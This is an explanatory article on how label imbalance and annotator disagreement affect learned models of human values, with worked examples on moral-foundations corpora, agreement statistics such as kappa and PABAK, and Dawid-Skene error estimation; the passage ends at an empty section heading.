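# Label imbalance and annotator disagreement in training learned models of human values

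## Learned models of human values and the labels behind them

A learned model of human values is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that predicts how people would judge a piece of text, for instance which moral concerns it expresses or how well it answers a question. Its developers collect examples, ask people to label them, and adjust the model until its predictions come close to the labels. Social scientists use these models to measure moral language in more text than they could read themselves, and AI developers use them to steer what language models write.

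Two properties of the labels make the job harder than filtering spam. People often disagree about how to label the same text, and carelessness explains only some of the disagreement. Most values are also rare, so the training data contains few examples of each. Researchers call this second problem label imbalance, meaning a large difference in frequency between labels, or between the presence and absence of one label.

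Much of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier of values has a fixed list of values to predict, such as care, fairness and purity, which are called value dimensions. For each dimension, it gives a probability that the text expresses that value.

A reward model takes a response to a prompt and returns a single number. It is trained on pairs of responses, each with a record of which one a person preferred. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, describe the aim as a scoring function that gives the preferred text the higher score. In the usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 means about 73%. Developers then use the score to train another model or to select among its outputs. The values behind each preference stay implicit.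 If one annotator prefers response A because it is more helpful and another prefers B because it is less likely to do harm, the data record only one vote for each.

### Two theories of what the values are

In Moral Foundations Theory, the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and their colleagues propose that people's moral concerns cluster into five "foundations", each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. Purity covers the sense that a body, place or object can be sacred, and that certain acts contaminate it. Some datasets have separate labels for the virtue and the vice of each foundation because a sentence often expresses one without the other. For example, a complaint about cruelty need not express any kindness. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues revised the theory by splitting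 fairness into equality, which concerns equal outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns reward according to merit.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values is broader because it includes nonmoral goals. Schwartz distinguishes ten values: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. On this view, two people who hold the same values can still disagree because they rank them differently, for example over whether privacy matters more than national security. Datasets in this tradition often use a finer division. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) groups 54 specific values into 20 categories, placing "be just", for example, under "Universalism: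 concern".

### One tweet, from annotation to decision

Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, give an example from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (MFTC), the most widely used dataset of its kind. In the tweet, the writer wants somebody to remind Donald Trump what respect and integrity mean, and adds, "Humility and compassion are necessary to serve as a leader." Two annotators labelled it care and one labelled it fairness. Both labels are plausible, since compassion is close to the definition of care, while integrity suggests honesty, which the corpus's coding guide lists under fairness. Authority could also be defended, because the tweet is about what a leader owes to the office, but none of the three annotators chose it.

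Each of these judgements is an annotation. To train a model on the tweet, a developer must turn the three annotations into a training target, and there are two common ways to do this.

The soft label is the share of annotators who chose each label: 0.67 for care, 0.33 for fairness and 0 for everything else. The majority label is the one most annotators chose, in this case care, with two votes of three. Because a tweet can express several foundations, the corpus's creators, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, apply the rule to each label separately in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*. They count a label as present when at least half of the annotators chose it, so fairness, with one vote of three, counts as absent.

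"At least half" is a looser standard than a true majority because it includes ties. If a fourth annotator had read the tweet and chosen fairness, both care and fairness would have had two of the four votes and become majority labels. Such ties are common. In the figures Hoover and colleagues report, they made up 52% to 70% of the majority labels from an even number of annotators in the five topics with more than one such label.

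*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) uses a typical model design. BERT, a language model that Google researchers trained on a large body of text, converts the tweet into a list of 768 numbers. A final layer uses learned weights to compute a weighted sum of these numbers as the score for each possible answer, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model only decides whether each foundation is present or absent, and that it gives care a score of 0.6 and fairness a score of −0.9. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the score, converts these into probabilities of 0.65 and 0.29 that the foundations are present.

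During training the developer compares each probability *p* with its target *y* through a loss, a number that grows as the two move apart. A common choice is cross-entropy:

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

For this tweet, the majority label sets *y* to 1 for care, and the loss keeps shrinking until *p* reaches 1. The soft label sets *y* to 0.67, and the loss is smallest when *p* is also 0.67.

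The last step converts the model's probabilities into marks. If the developer's rule is to mark every foundation whose probability exceeds one half, the model marks care but not fairness after either kind of training. Any trace of the fairness reading would appear only in the probability, so anyone who sees only the final marks cannot tell this tweet from one that all three annotators labelled care.

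### The corpora

The MFTC, a companion corpus from Reddit, and the Touché23-ValueEval arguments have become standard corpora in this research. ValuePrism is much larger and differs from all three in who wrote its labels.

The MFTC, which appeared in 2020, holds 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including the Black Lives Matter movement, Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US presidential election. At least three annotators labelled each tweet, choosing among ten moral labels (the five virtues and the five vices) and "nonmoral". The annotators were undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California who went through repeated training sessions. Hoover and colleagues report 13 annotators, while Ren and colleagues and Falk and Lapesa both report 23. In training, Hoover and colleagues asked the annotators to be consistent without neglecting their own judgement, arguing that there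 is no objective standard for checking a moral label and that forced consensus would hide real variation.

They also published the annotators' political leanings and moral values, which few corpora include. Ten of the 13 placed themselves on the liberal side of the political scale. On a questionnaire that scores each foundation from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity. On the whole, then, the people labeling tweets for purity cared little about it themselves. This is a reason to check whether they missed it, though it doesn't show that they did.

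*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (MFRC; Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) follows the same method with a smaller team of annotators. The researchers trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then kept five for their reliability and commitment. These five labelled 16,123 comments from 12 Reddit forums, again with at least three annotators per comment. The labels are the six foundations of the revised theory, "thin morality" for comments that pass a moral judgement without drawing on any particular foundation, and a nonmoral label. Purity is even scarcer here, as the majority label of 323 comments (2%), compared with 2,032 for care.

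Touché23-ValueEval contains 9,324 short arguments labelled with values from Schwartz's tradition. The arguments come from six sources, including a tenth-century Islamic religious text, a Chinese question-and-answer site and a citizens' forum on the future of the European Union, but nearly four fifths come from a single collection that crowdworkers wrote on set topics. Each argument consists of a conclusion, a premise and a stance for or against. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had three crowdworkers mark each argument for all 54 values. Falk and Lapesa count 38 annotators in total, who worked from more prescriptive guidelines than the students who labelled tweets and Reddit comments. Their task was also slightly different, because they marked the values behind an argument, which the argument may never mention, whereas moral-foundations annotators mark concerns that the text expresses.

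*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 values, rights and duties attached to 31,000 everyday situations. Each entry has an explanation and a label for whether it supports the action, opposes it or could go either way. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty is marked as opposing the action and the friend's well-being as supporting it. People wrote the situations as questions to Delphi, an online demonstration of a model that gives moral verdicts. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, generated the values, rights and duties, along with their explanations and labels.

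Sorensen and colleagues checked GPT-4's output against human opinion. They showed a tenth of the data to crowdworkers, and all three raters approved 91% of the values, rights and duties and 87% of the support-or-oppose labels. When asked for anything GPT-4 had missed, the crowdworkers made suggestions 0.35% of the time. These results are good evidence that the data are plausible. They are weaker evidence that the data match the values people would have named unprompted, because it is easy to approve a reasonable item on a list and, as the researchers note, the crowdworkers did not find it easy to think of additions. In a separate study, 613 people from varied backgrounds recorded whether they agreed with 683 of the entries. This study captures real human disagreement, but it covers only 100 situations.

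When a dataset is reused, it is easy to lose track of whether its labels came from people or from a model. Parappan and Henao use ValuePrism to study subjective labelling and describe each explanation as the reasoning of "the annotator", although the annotator for these data is GPT-4. A model trained on ValuePrism learns GPT-4's account of where people's values conflict. That account may be quite good, but it is not a sample of actual disagreement between people.

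### Base rates, and why accuracy misleads

The base rate of a label is the share of items, or of annotations, that have it. For example, if 93 of 1,000 annotations mark purity, the base rate of purity is 9.3%. Ren and colleagues counted all 128,418 annotations in the MFTC, combining each foundation's virtue and vice. Subtracting from their counts gives the last column below.

| Foundation | Annotations that mark it | Base rate | Accuracy of a model that never predicts it |
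|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 11,982 | 9.33% | 90.7% |
| Loyalty | 17,437 | 13.58% | 86.4% |
| Authority | 18,473 | 14.39% | 85.6% |
| Fairness | 24,635 | 19.18% | 80.8% |
| Care | 26,141 | 20.36% | 79.6% |

The three rarest foundations are also the three on which annotators agree least.

These figures don't measure how often moral language occurs on Twitter, because the tweets were not sampled at random. Hoover and colleagues found moral tweets too scarce for that, even on topics they had picked for their moral content. For each topic, they instead scored tweets by their similarity to lists of moral words and took the 500 highest for each of the ten virtues and vices, plus about 500 with scores near zero. Purity's share is 9.33% even after this deliberate search for it. Trager and colleagues enriched the Reddit corpus in a similar way. Base rates also vary by topic. Degradation is a majority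 label for 14% of the Hurricane Sandy tweets but only 0.5% of those about the 2015 Baltimore protests. The rates also depend on how labels are counted. Using majority labels for whole tweets and counting the virtue and the vice separately, purity applies to 2.6% of the corpus and degradation to 6.1%.

The last column of the table shows that plain accuracy, the share of predictions that match the label, is misleading for rare values. A model that answers "no purity" for every text is wrong on the 11,982 annotations that mark purity and right on the other 116,436, so it is 90.7% accurate even though it has learned nothing. The rarer the value, the higher this kind of model's accuracy.

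Precision and recall reveal failures on rare labels that accuracy can hide. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cases that it finds. If 93 of 1,000 annotations mark purity, and a model predicts purity 60 times and is right 45 times, its precision is 45 out of 60, or 0.75, and its recall is 45 out of 93, or 0.48. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.59, which is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average would be. The model makes 63 mistakes, so its accuracy is 93.7%, only three points higher than that of a model that never predicts purity and therefore has a recall of zero.

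Macro F1 is the average of each label's F1, with every label weighted equally. For example, a model with an F1 of 0.59 on purity and 0.75 on care has a macro F1 of 0.67 across the two, even though care is more than twice as common. Ren and colleagues treat each foundation as a choice between virtue, vice and absent, and average over those three classes, so "absent" counts for a third of the average. A model that never predicts purity would have an F1 of about 0.951 on "absent", and their ordinary fine-tuned BERT has 0.955. Nearly everything BERT has learned about purity shows up in the other two classes, where its F1 is 0.335 for virtue and 0.398 for vice.

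All of these measures evaluate a model's decisions, whereas calibration concerns the probabilities behind them. A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so if it gives 100 predictions a probability of 0.8 each, about 80 should be correct. When labels are contested, the observed frequency can be either the share of predictions that match the majority label or the share of annotators who chose the label. In the second sense, a prediction of 0.67 for care is well calibrated when two thirds of the annotators chose care. Joris Baan and colleagues, whom Falk and Lapesa follow, regard both kinds of calibration as necessary for a fair and reliable system.

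The two standards give different results on disputed items, though. If 100 tweets like the one about humility and compassion each get two of three votes for care, the majority label is always care. A model that gives care a probability of 0.99 on all of them is almost perfectly calibrated to correct predictions, but it overstates the annotators' support by 32 percentage points. A model that gives 0.67 matches the annotators' votes but is badly underconfident as a predictor of the majority label, which it gets right on all 100 tweets.

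## How rare labels and disagreement distort the training data

Rare values are hard for a classifier to learn even when annotators label them perfectly. *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (Lin, Hoover and colleagues, 2017) described this problem in an early study of 4,191 tweets about Hurricane Sandy. By the majority vote of three annotators, 43% of the tweets expressed a concern with care, but only 159 (3.8%) expressed a concern with purity. Lin and colleagues warned that such "extreme imbalance" biases a classifier towards predicting that a value is absent and gives it too few examples of the value to represent the many ways people express it.

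Annotator disagreement makes the problem of rare labels worse. At the same error rate, a larger share of a rare label's examples will be wrong than of a common label's, and a majority vote can remove many of the rare label's real cases. Rarity also lowers the usual measures of agreement, so one value can look more disputed than another only because it comes up less often.

### Agreement beyond chance

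The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It has the same weakness as accuracy. Two annotators who each marked purity on a random 5% of tweets, without reading any of them, would agree on 90.5% of the tweets, nearly always because neither had marked purity.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

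Here *A* is raw agreement and *C* is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their marking rate but chose items at random. If the two annotators apply the label to shares *a* and *b* of the items, then *C* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). For the pair who never read the tweets, *A* and *C* are both 0.905, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Fleiss's kappa, which Hoover and colleagues used for the MFTC, extends the idea to more than two annotators by averaging over pairs.

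Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D* / *E*

If *k* of a tweet's *m* annotators marked the label, the share of annotator pairs who disagree is 2*k*(*m* − *k*) / (*m*(*m* − 1)), which is two thirds for a vote of two to one. *D* is the average of this share over all tweets, weighted by each tweet's number of annotations. *E* is the same formula applied to every annotation in the dataset as if they all belonged to one tweet. Alpha works when different annotators label different items, which is why Ren and colleagues chose it for the MFTC, where the average annotator labelled about a seventh of the tweets and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common.

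The third measure, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, is simpler than its name:

PABAK = 2*A* − 1

This is kappa with *C* fixed at 0.5. "Prevalence" means base rate, and "bias" means that one annotator marks the label more often than another.

Raw agreement can rise as a label becomes rarer, even if annotators are no more accurate. Suppose that every tweet has a true answer and that annotators make errors independently. Each has a sensitivity of 0.8, so they mark a label 80% of the time when it is present, and a specificity of 0.9, so they leave it out 90% of the time when it is absent. When the label is present, two annotators agree if both mark it (0.64) or both miss it (0.04), for a total of 0.68. When it is absent, they agree if both leave it out (0.81) or both mark it (0.01), for a total of 0.82. At a base rate of 50%, raw agreement is 0.75. At 10%, it rises to 0.81 because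 most tweets lack the label, and annotators agree more often on those.

| True base rate | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | PABAK | Chance that a second annotator confirms a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 72% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 43% |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 20% |

The annotators are equally skilled in every row. Kappa falls because chance agreement rises faster than raw agreement, while PABAK rises because it depends on raw agreement alone. Alpha behaves like kappa here, and on a large dataset the two are almost equal when annotators apply the label at the same rate.

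### What a majority vote does to a rare label

Developers usually train on the combined label, so the quality of the vote matters more than that of any one annotator. With three of the annotators above, the probability that at least two mark a label is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896 when the label is present and 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028 when it is absent. The vote is more accurate than a single annotator in both cases, since one annotator's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1.

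At these rates, if 50% of 1,000 tweets express the value, the vote produces 448 correct positive labels and 14 false ones, so 97% of the positives are right. At a base rate of 10%, it produces 90 correct positives and 25 false ones, so only 78% are right. At 2%, false positives outnumber correct ones by 27 to 18. Yet the share of all labels that are right rises from 93% at a base rate of 50% to 96% at 10%, because more tweets lack the value and the vote is more often right about those. A developer who checked only overall label accuracy would think the rarer value had cleaner data.

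The reliability of a label also depends on the number of annotators, which varies by topic in the MFTC. Most tweets about the 2016 election have four annotators, most about Black Lives Matter have five, and most in the other topics have three. Since the corpus counts ties as present, a positive label takes two votes of four on an election tweet and three of five on a Black Lives Matter tweet. With the annotators from the example and a base rate of 10%, 78% of positive labels would be correct with three annotators, 67% with four and 92% with five. The fourth annotator makes positive labels less reliable because two votes are still enough, but one more person can vote for the label by mistake.

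These annotators add false cases of a rare value, while annotators who are cautious or don't notice the value miss real ones. Suppose each annotator has a sensitivity of only 0.4 and a specificity of 0.95. When a label truly applies, at least two of three annotators mark it only 35% of the time. A label that applies to 10% of tweets therefore ends up on about 4% of them after a majority vote. The individual annotations would mark it 8.5% of the time, so the vote discards about half of the apparent cases. A model trained on the result learns that the value is less than half as common as it really is, and about 65 of every 100 real cases serve as negative examples in its training.

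The MFTC doesn't show a loss on that scale for purity. Purity or its vice, degradation, appears in 9.3% of annotations and is a majority label for between 6.1% and 8.7% of tweets. The comparison is rough because ties count in the label's favour and tweets with more annotators contribute more annotations. It also leaves out cases that every annotator missed.

That last problem also limits the worked example, because real annotators' errors are not independent. Early in the work on the MFTC, annotators discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels afterwards. They were also students at one university. If all three annotators miss the same religious allusion in a tweet, they agree, and voting cannot correct the error. The example's assumption that each tweet has a true answer is even more doubtful. For some tweets there may be no fact about whether purity is present, in which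 case some of what the example counts as error is a difference in how people read moral language.

### Kappa or PABAK

Researchers disagree about whether kappa or PABAK describes a dataset with rare labels more fairly. Those who prefer PABAK argue that kappa depends on how common a label is as well as on the annotators' skill. Lin and colleagues drew their Hurricane Sandy tweets at random and found purity concerns in 3.8% of them. In the MFTC's tweets on the same hurricane, which Hoover and colleagues selected largely for their moral language, degradation alone was the majority label for 14%. If these were the true base rates, the annotators in the worked example would get a kappa of 0.16 on the random sample and 0.37 on the selected one. The difference would come entirely from how the researchers picked the tweets, but a reader could mistake it for a difference in how well the two teams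 were trained.

Lin and colleagues therefore reported PABAK, a measure suited to imbalanced data. Hoover and colleagues published both kappa and PABAK for each virtue and vice, so that readers could see how much the base rate had affected kappa. Their kappas were all relatively low, but they judged the PABAK values reasonably high.

A high PABAK is weak evidence on a rare label. PABAK fixes chance agreement at 0.5, which assumes that a careless annotator would mark purity on half of all tweets, and nobody does that. Two annotators who each mark a random 5% of tweets would have a PABAK of 0.81. That is the start of "almost perfect" on the scale Lin and colleagues used, which J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed for ordinary kappa. At the 3.8% rate of purity in the Hurricane Sandy tweets, random marking would give 0.85. Lin and colleagues describe their agreement as ranging from moderate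 to almost perfect, but for purity, even an almost perfect score wouldn't show that the annotators could recognise it.

PABAK can also rank annotators in the wrong order. At a base rate of 10%, the cautious annotators who miss 60% of real cases have a PABAK of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for those who miss 20%. Kappa reverses the order, at 0.14 and 0.31, which matches the accuracy of their majority labels, 93% for the cautious annotators and 96% for the others.

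Kappa is a more useful warning about training data than PABAK because it falls as the positive labels become less trustworthy. But it is a poor basis for comparing values with different base rates, or for concluding that people find one value more subjective than another. PABAK is just raw agreement on a different scale. The last column of the table above, the chance that a second annotator confirms the first one's mark, is easier to understand than either and directly measures agreement on the rare label. Estimates of sensitivity and specificity would be better still, but they require annotators who overlap on many items. Ren and colleagues found the overlap in the MFTC too patchy to estimate annotators' ability and tweets' difficulty for the corpus as a whole.

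### Agreement on each value

In the MFTC, Ren and colleagues found low to moderate alpha on all five foundations, with noticeably lower values for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. They take this as a sign that these three foundations are more subjective, and connect it to findings in psychology that fewer people endorse them.

Base rates could explain part of the gap without any difference in subjectivity. If annotators had a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.97 on every foundation, they would be equally good at recognising purity and care. If 9.4% of tweets truly expressed purity and 25.9% expressed care, these annotators would mark the two foundations at almost exactly the rates in the corpus, 9.3% and 20.4%, but their kappa would be 0.45 for purity and 0.53 for care.

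The order of the foundations changes in other material. In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) extended CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to also group them by moral content. To get enough labelled images, they trained a classifier on 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated, and used it to label thousands more. To check the classifier against human judgment, they had twelve annotators label 200 images, with three annotators per image, and dropped one annotator whose answers barely varied.

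| Foundation | Alpha | Images with a consensus | Classifier's kappa with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.417 | 85.1% | 0.451 |
| Purity | 0.397 | 93.8% | 0.216 |
| Loyalty | 0.293 | 88.4% | 0.338 |
| Authority | 0.217 | 83.7% | 0.024 |
| Fairness | 0.184 | 94.6% | 0.233 |

Condez and colleagues describe these alphas as comparable to the agreement in the MFTC and the Reddit corpus (MFRC), and in some cases higher. Purity has the second-highest agreement here, while fairness, which has some of the highest agreement in the MFTC, has the lowest. This is evidence that low agreement is not a fixed property of purity. But the sample is small, and the published margins are ±0.190 for purity and ±0.145 for fairness, so the exact order could easily change with another 200 images.

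Fairness has the lowest alpha and also the highest share of images with a consensus, as one would expect if few of the images involved fairness. Annotators would agree that it was absent from most images, which would raise the consensus figure, but alpha would be low because it discounts that kind of agreement. Condez and colleagues attribute the low alpha to cultural differences over what is fair. That may be right, but the agreement figures alone are not enough to distinguish this explanation from a low base rate.

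*The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement by topic instead of by value, for 25,671 posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. Kappa runs from 0.45 on posts about people's livelihoods to 0.92 on posts about protecting animals. For the topic "Voluntary Army", kappa is 0.49 but PABAK, which adjusts for uneven labels, is 0.73, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from the imbalance. For people's livelihoods, PABAK is only 0.50, so annotators did give different answers on many posts, even though 70% of the posts have the same label, "non-moral".

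Purity is again the rarest foundation, on 5.1% of the Weibo posts, and Cao and colleagues may have made it rarer by keeping only the most significant label when a post received several, as posts often did. If a value tends to appear alongside a more prominent one, keeping one label removes it even when every annotator noticed it. The annotators also discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which would inflate the agreement figures if the researchers calculated them afterwards.

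### Does low agreement cause low accuracy?

Models tend to do worst on the values that annotators agree on least. In the MFTC, Ren and colleagues' ordinary BERT classifier has a macro F1 of 0.697 on fairness and 0.674 on care, but 0.621 on loyalty, 0.573 on authority and 0.563 on purity. The last three foundations have the lowest agreement, but they are also the rarest. With only five foundations, and with agreement and frequency varying together, the correlation between agreement and accuracy is not enough to determine whether disagreement or rarity lowers the scores.

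Part of the pattern would appear even if the model made no mistakes, because Ren and colleagues score these predictions against individual annotations. If a model that always gives the true answer were scored against one annotator with the sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9 used earlier, its F1 on the positive class would be 0.84 at a base rate of 50% and 0.59 at 10%. At the lower rate, more than half of the annotator's positive labels are false, and the scoring counts each of them as a case that the model missed. A low score on a rare value can therefore come from the test labels alone.

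The Hurricane Sandy study partly avoids the problem because two of its foundations have similar base rates. Fairness applies to 15.9% of the tweets and loyalty to 13.7%. When Lin and colleagues added background information from Wikipedia to the tweets, their model had an F-score of 0.707 on fairness and 0.503 on loyalty. The small difference in base rate is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A fourth person, with minimal training, labelled 300 of the tweets and also did better on fairness (0.766) than on loyalty (0.622), so loyalty was harder for both the person and the model. On those 300 tweets, however, the model's gap shrank to less than three points, so this is weak evidence at best.

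Even a solid result of this kind would leave another explanation open. Some values are harder to recognise because people express them indirectly. Lin and colleagues cite a tweet calling for a balance between "individual responsibility and collective obligation". Annotators labelled it loyalty, but the model did not, since none of the words is typical of loyalty. Indirect language could make people disagree and also make a model fail, without the disagreement causing the failure.

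The fourth annotator scored 0.618 on purity, their lowest score on any foundation, and the model scored 0.548. Unlike the model, a person doesn't need hundreds of labelled tweets to learn what purity is, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the annotator's low score. However, if purity was as rare in the sample as in the full dataset, that score is based on only about 11 tweets.

Ren and colleagues' experiment gives stronger evidence that scarcity alone doesn't explain the poor predictions for purity. When they gave the classifier each annotator's identity, macro F1 on purity rose from 0.563 to 0.729, slightly above authority and loyalty, although the tweets and base rate were unchanged. Differences between annotators therefore had much to do with the ordinary classifier's weaker predictions of individual annotations. The experiment doesn't show whether those differences also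 make a model worse at predicting the majority label.

An experiment could separate the effects of rarity and disagreement by changing one at a time. To test rarity, a developer could remove care tweets from the training data until care was as rare as purity, without changing the remaining labels. If the score on care fell to the score on purity, rarity would be enough to explain the difference. To test disagreement, the developer could keep all the tweets and replace each majority label with the label of one randomly chosen annotator. This adds noise but preserves the real pattern of disagreement, which flipping labels at random would not.

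The reverse test is to collect more annotations for the same purity tweets. In the worked example with a 10% base rate, going from three annotators to nine would raise the share of positive labels that are correct from 78% to 99%, if errors are independent. If a model trained on the improved labels still did badly on purity, the likely causes would be too few examples, indirect language or errors that all the annotators share. All the models would have to be tested on the same tweets, with labels from many annotators and with care and purity equally common. Otherwise a change in the test data could look like a change in what the model had learned.

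## The case for correcting the labels

Some disagreement comes from mistakes, and a model trained on the wrong labels repeats them. Annotators who read thousands of tweets get tired, miss cues and misread the guidelines. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that considers annotators' mood and fatigue when choosing among them, assuming that many internal and external factors affect how well people label.

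Some errors are plain to anyone who reads the text. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tweet in the MFTC that reads "no justice, no peace", which annotators labelled degradation and nonmoral, though neither label fits. Other errors come from a lack of background knowledge. In *On Label Quality in Class Imbalance Setting* (Alshehri, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2022), three students judged how a reader's comment related to a Daily Mail article. Seeing the connection took some knowledge of Arab and European politics in 2016. Two students called the comment irrelevant and outvoted the one who saw the connection.

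More data won't fix errors that run mostly in one direction. With the cautious annotators described earlier, who miss 60% of the real cases of a value, a majority vote labels only 35% of the tweets that express it. If the model can't distinguish those tweets from one another, it minimizes cross-entropy loss by giving each a probability of 0.35, so a threshold of one half excludes them all. Another 100,000 tweets from the same annotators would only bring the model closer to 0.35. Soft labels don't solve the problem either, since the average share of votes for these tweets is 0.40, still below the threshold. If the test labels come from the same annotators, they miss real cases at the same rate, and the test score will overstate the model's performance.

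### Estimating each annotator's errors

A majority vote gives careless annotators the same weight as careful ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene designed it for medical records, where clinicians' observations of a patient can differ and nobody knows the patient's true state.

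In their model, each item has one hidden true label. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each possible true label. When annotators judge only whether purity is present, the matrix contains the annotator's sensitivity and specificity and the two corresponding error rates. The model also assumes that annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as the model's key assumption.

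Either the true labels or the error rates would be easy to estimate if the other were known. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess at the labels, such as each item's share of votes, then alternates between estimating the error rates from the labels and the labels from the error rates.

1. For each item, calculate the probability of each possible true label *k* from the current estimates:

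   P(*k* | votes) ∝ π(*k*) × ∏ θⱼ(*k*, *v*ⱼ)

π(*k*) is the base rate of label *k*, *v*ⱼ is annotator *j*'s answer, and θⱼ(*k*, *v*ⱼ) is the probability that annotator *j* gives that answer when the true label is *k*. The product runs over the annotators who labelled the item.

2. Use those probabilities to update the estimates. The new π(*k*) is the average of P(*k* | votes) over all items. The new θⱼ(*k*, *v*) is the sum of P(*k* | votes) over the items to which annotator *j* gave answer *v*, divided by the same sum over all the items that annotator *j* labelled.

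The developer repeats the steps until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure".

Suppose purity has a base rate of 10%. Ana has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99, while Ben and Carl each have a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9. Ana marks a tweet as purity and the others don't. The odds that purity is present start at 1 to 9. Ana's mark multiplies them by 0.6/0.01, or 60, because she hardly ever marks purity by mistake. Ben's and Carl's answers each lower the odds by less than half, multiplying them by 0.5/0.9, because both miss half of the real cases. The result is a 67% chance that purity is present, although a majority vote would have recorded it as absent.

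The denominator in step 2 matters when annotators label only part of a corpus, as they did in the MFTC. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives a version of the formula for language models that all label the same items, in which the denominator sums over the whole dataset. For an annotator who labelled a seventh of the tweets, that version would give a sensitivity of around 0.14 even if every label were correct.

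*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) fits a variant of the model to the MFTC, the Reddit corpus and a large collection of news extracts. It adds a weak prior assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. Without such an assumption, the model would fit the data equally well with "present" and "absent" swapped. The paper estimates that human annotators miss 52.7% of real cases on average and wrongly mark the value as present in 10.1% of texts that lack it. For purity in the MFTC, the estimates are 59.1% and 7.3%.

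Those figures would make the annotators far more cautious than the ones in the worked example, who miss only 20%. But the figures depend on the model's assumption that each text has one true label. An annotator with an unusual but consistent idea of purity gets a poor confusion matrix, and the algorithm then discounts their votes as it would an inattentive annotator's.

### Why the annotators must overlap

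The method estimates an annotator's accuracy only by comparing their answers with other people's answers on the same items. When two annotators answer a yes-or-no question, there are four possible patterns of votes, and their frequencies give three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns (the base rate, two sensitivities and two specificities), so many combinations of values fit the data equally well. Three annotators produce eight patterns and seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, so the data can determine the values, except that a solution with "present" and "absent" swapped fits equally well.

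*Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) points out that when Dawid and Skene published their algorithm, nobody had established under what conditions it would find a unique answer. One of the later guarantees covered only yes-or-no labels in datasets where every annotator had labelled every item.

The MFTC has at least three annotators per tweet, which is enough to compare annotators within a group who labelled the same tweets. Comparing annotators across groups is harder. Ren and colleagues drew a network connecting annotators who had labelled at least 500 of the same tweets, and it split into separate clusters. The cutoff exaggerates the separation, since two people with 400 tweets in common would appear unconnected, but some groups have no tweets in common.

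Because of this gap, annotators in different clusters can't be compared on a common scale of skill. GLAD, an extension of the Dawid-Skene model, gives each annotator an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the chance of a correct label at 1/(1 + e^−αβ). This chance depends only on the product of the two, so doubling the ability of everyone in one cluster and halving the easiness of every tweet they labelled would leave the predictions the same. Someone from another cluster who had labelled some of those tweets would link the two scales. Without such a person, a cluster with high agreement may have better annotators or just easier tweets.

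The plain Dawid-Skene model has no easiness term, so a developer can fit it to each cluster separately. Each cluster then gets its own "true" label, a weighted consensus of its members. If one cluster took purity to cover only religion and another included disgust at dirty politics, there would be two definitions of purity under one name, and nothing in the output would show it.

Fitting one model to the whole corpus creates a different problem if the model uses a single base rate for each label, as Skorski and Landowska's does. The majority-label rate for degradation is 14% in the Hurricane Sandy tweets and 0.5% in the Baltimore tweets. If these were the true rates, two votes out of three for degradation from the annotators in the worked example would imply a 70% chance of degradation in a hurricane tweet and a 7% chance in a Baltimore tweet. With the corpus-wide rate of 6.1%, the model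 would give both tweets a 48% chance.

A separate base rate for each topic would fix the second problem. Fixing the first would require annotators from every cluster to label a common batch of tweets. Planning that batch before annotation starts is much easier than tracking down the annotators years later.

### Where an extra label helps most

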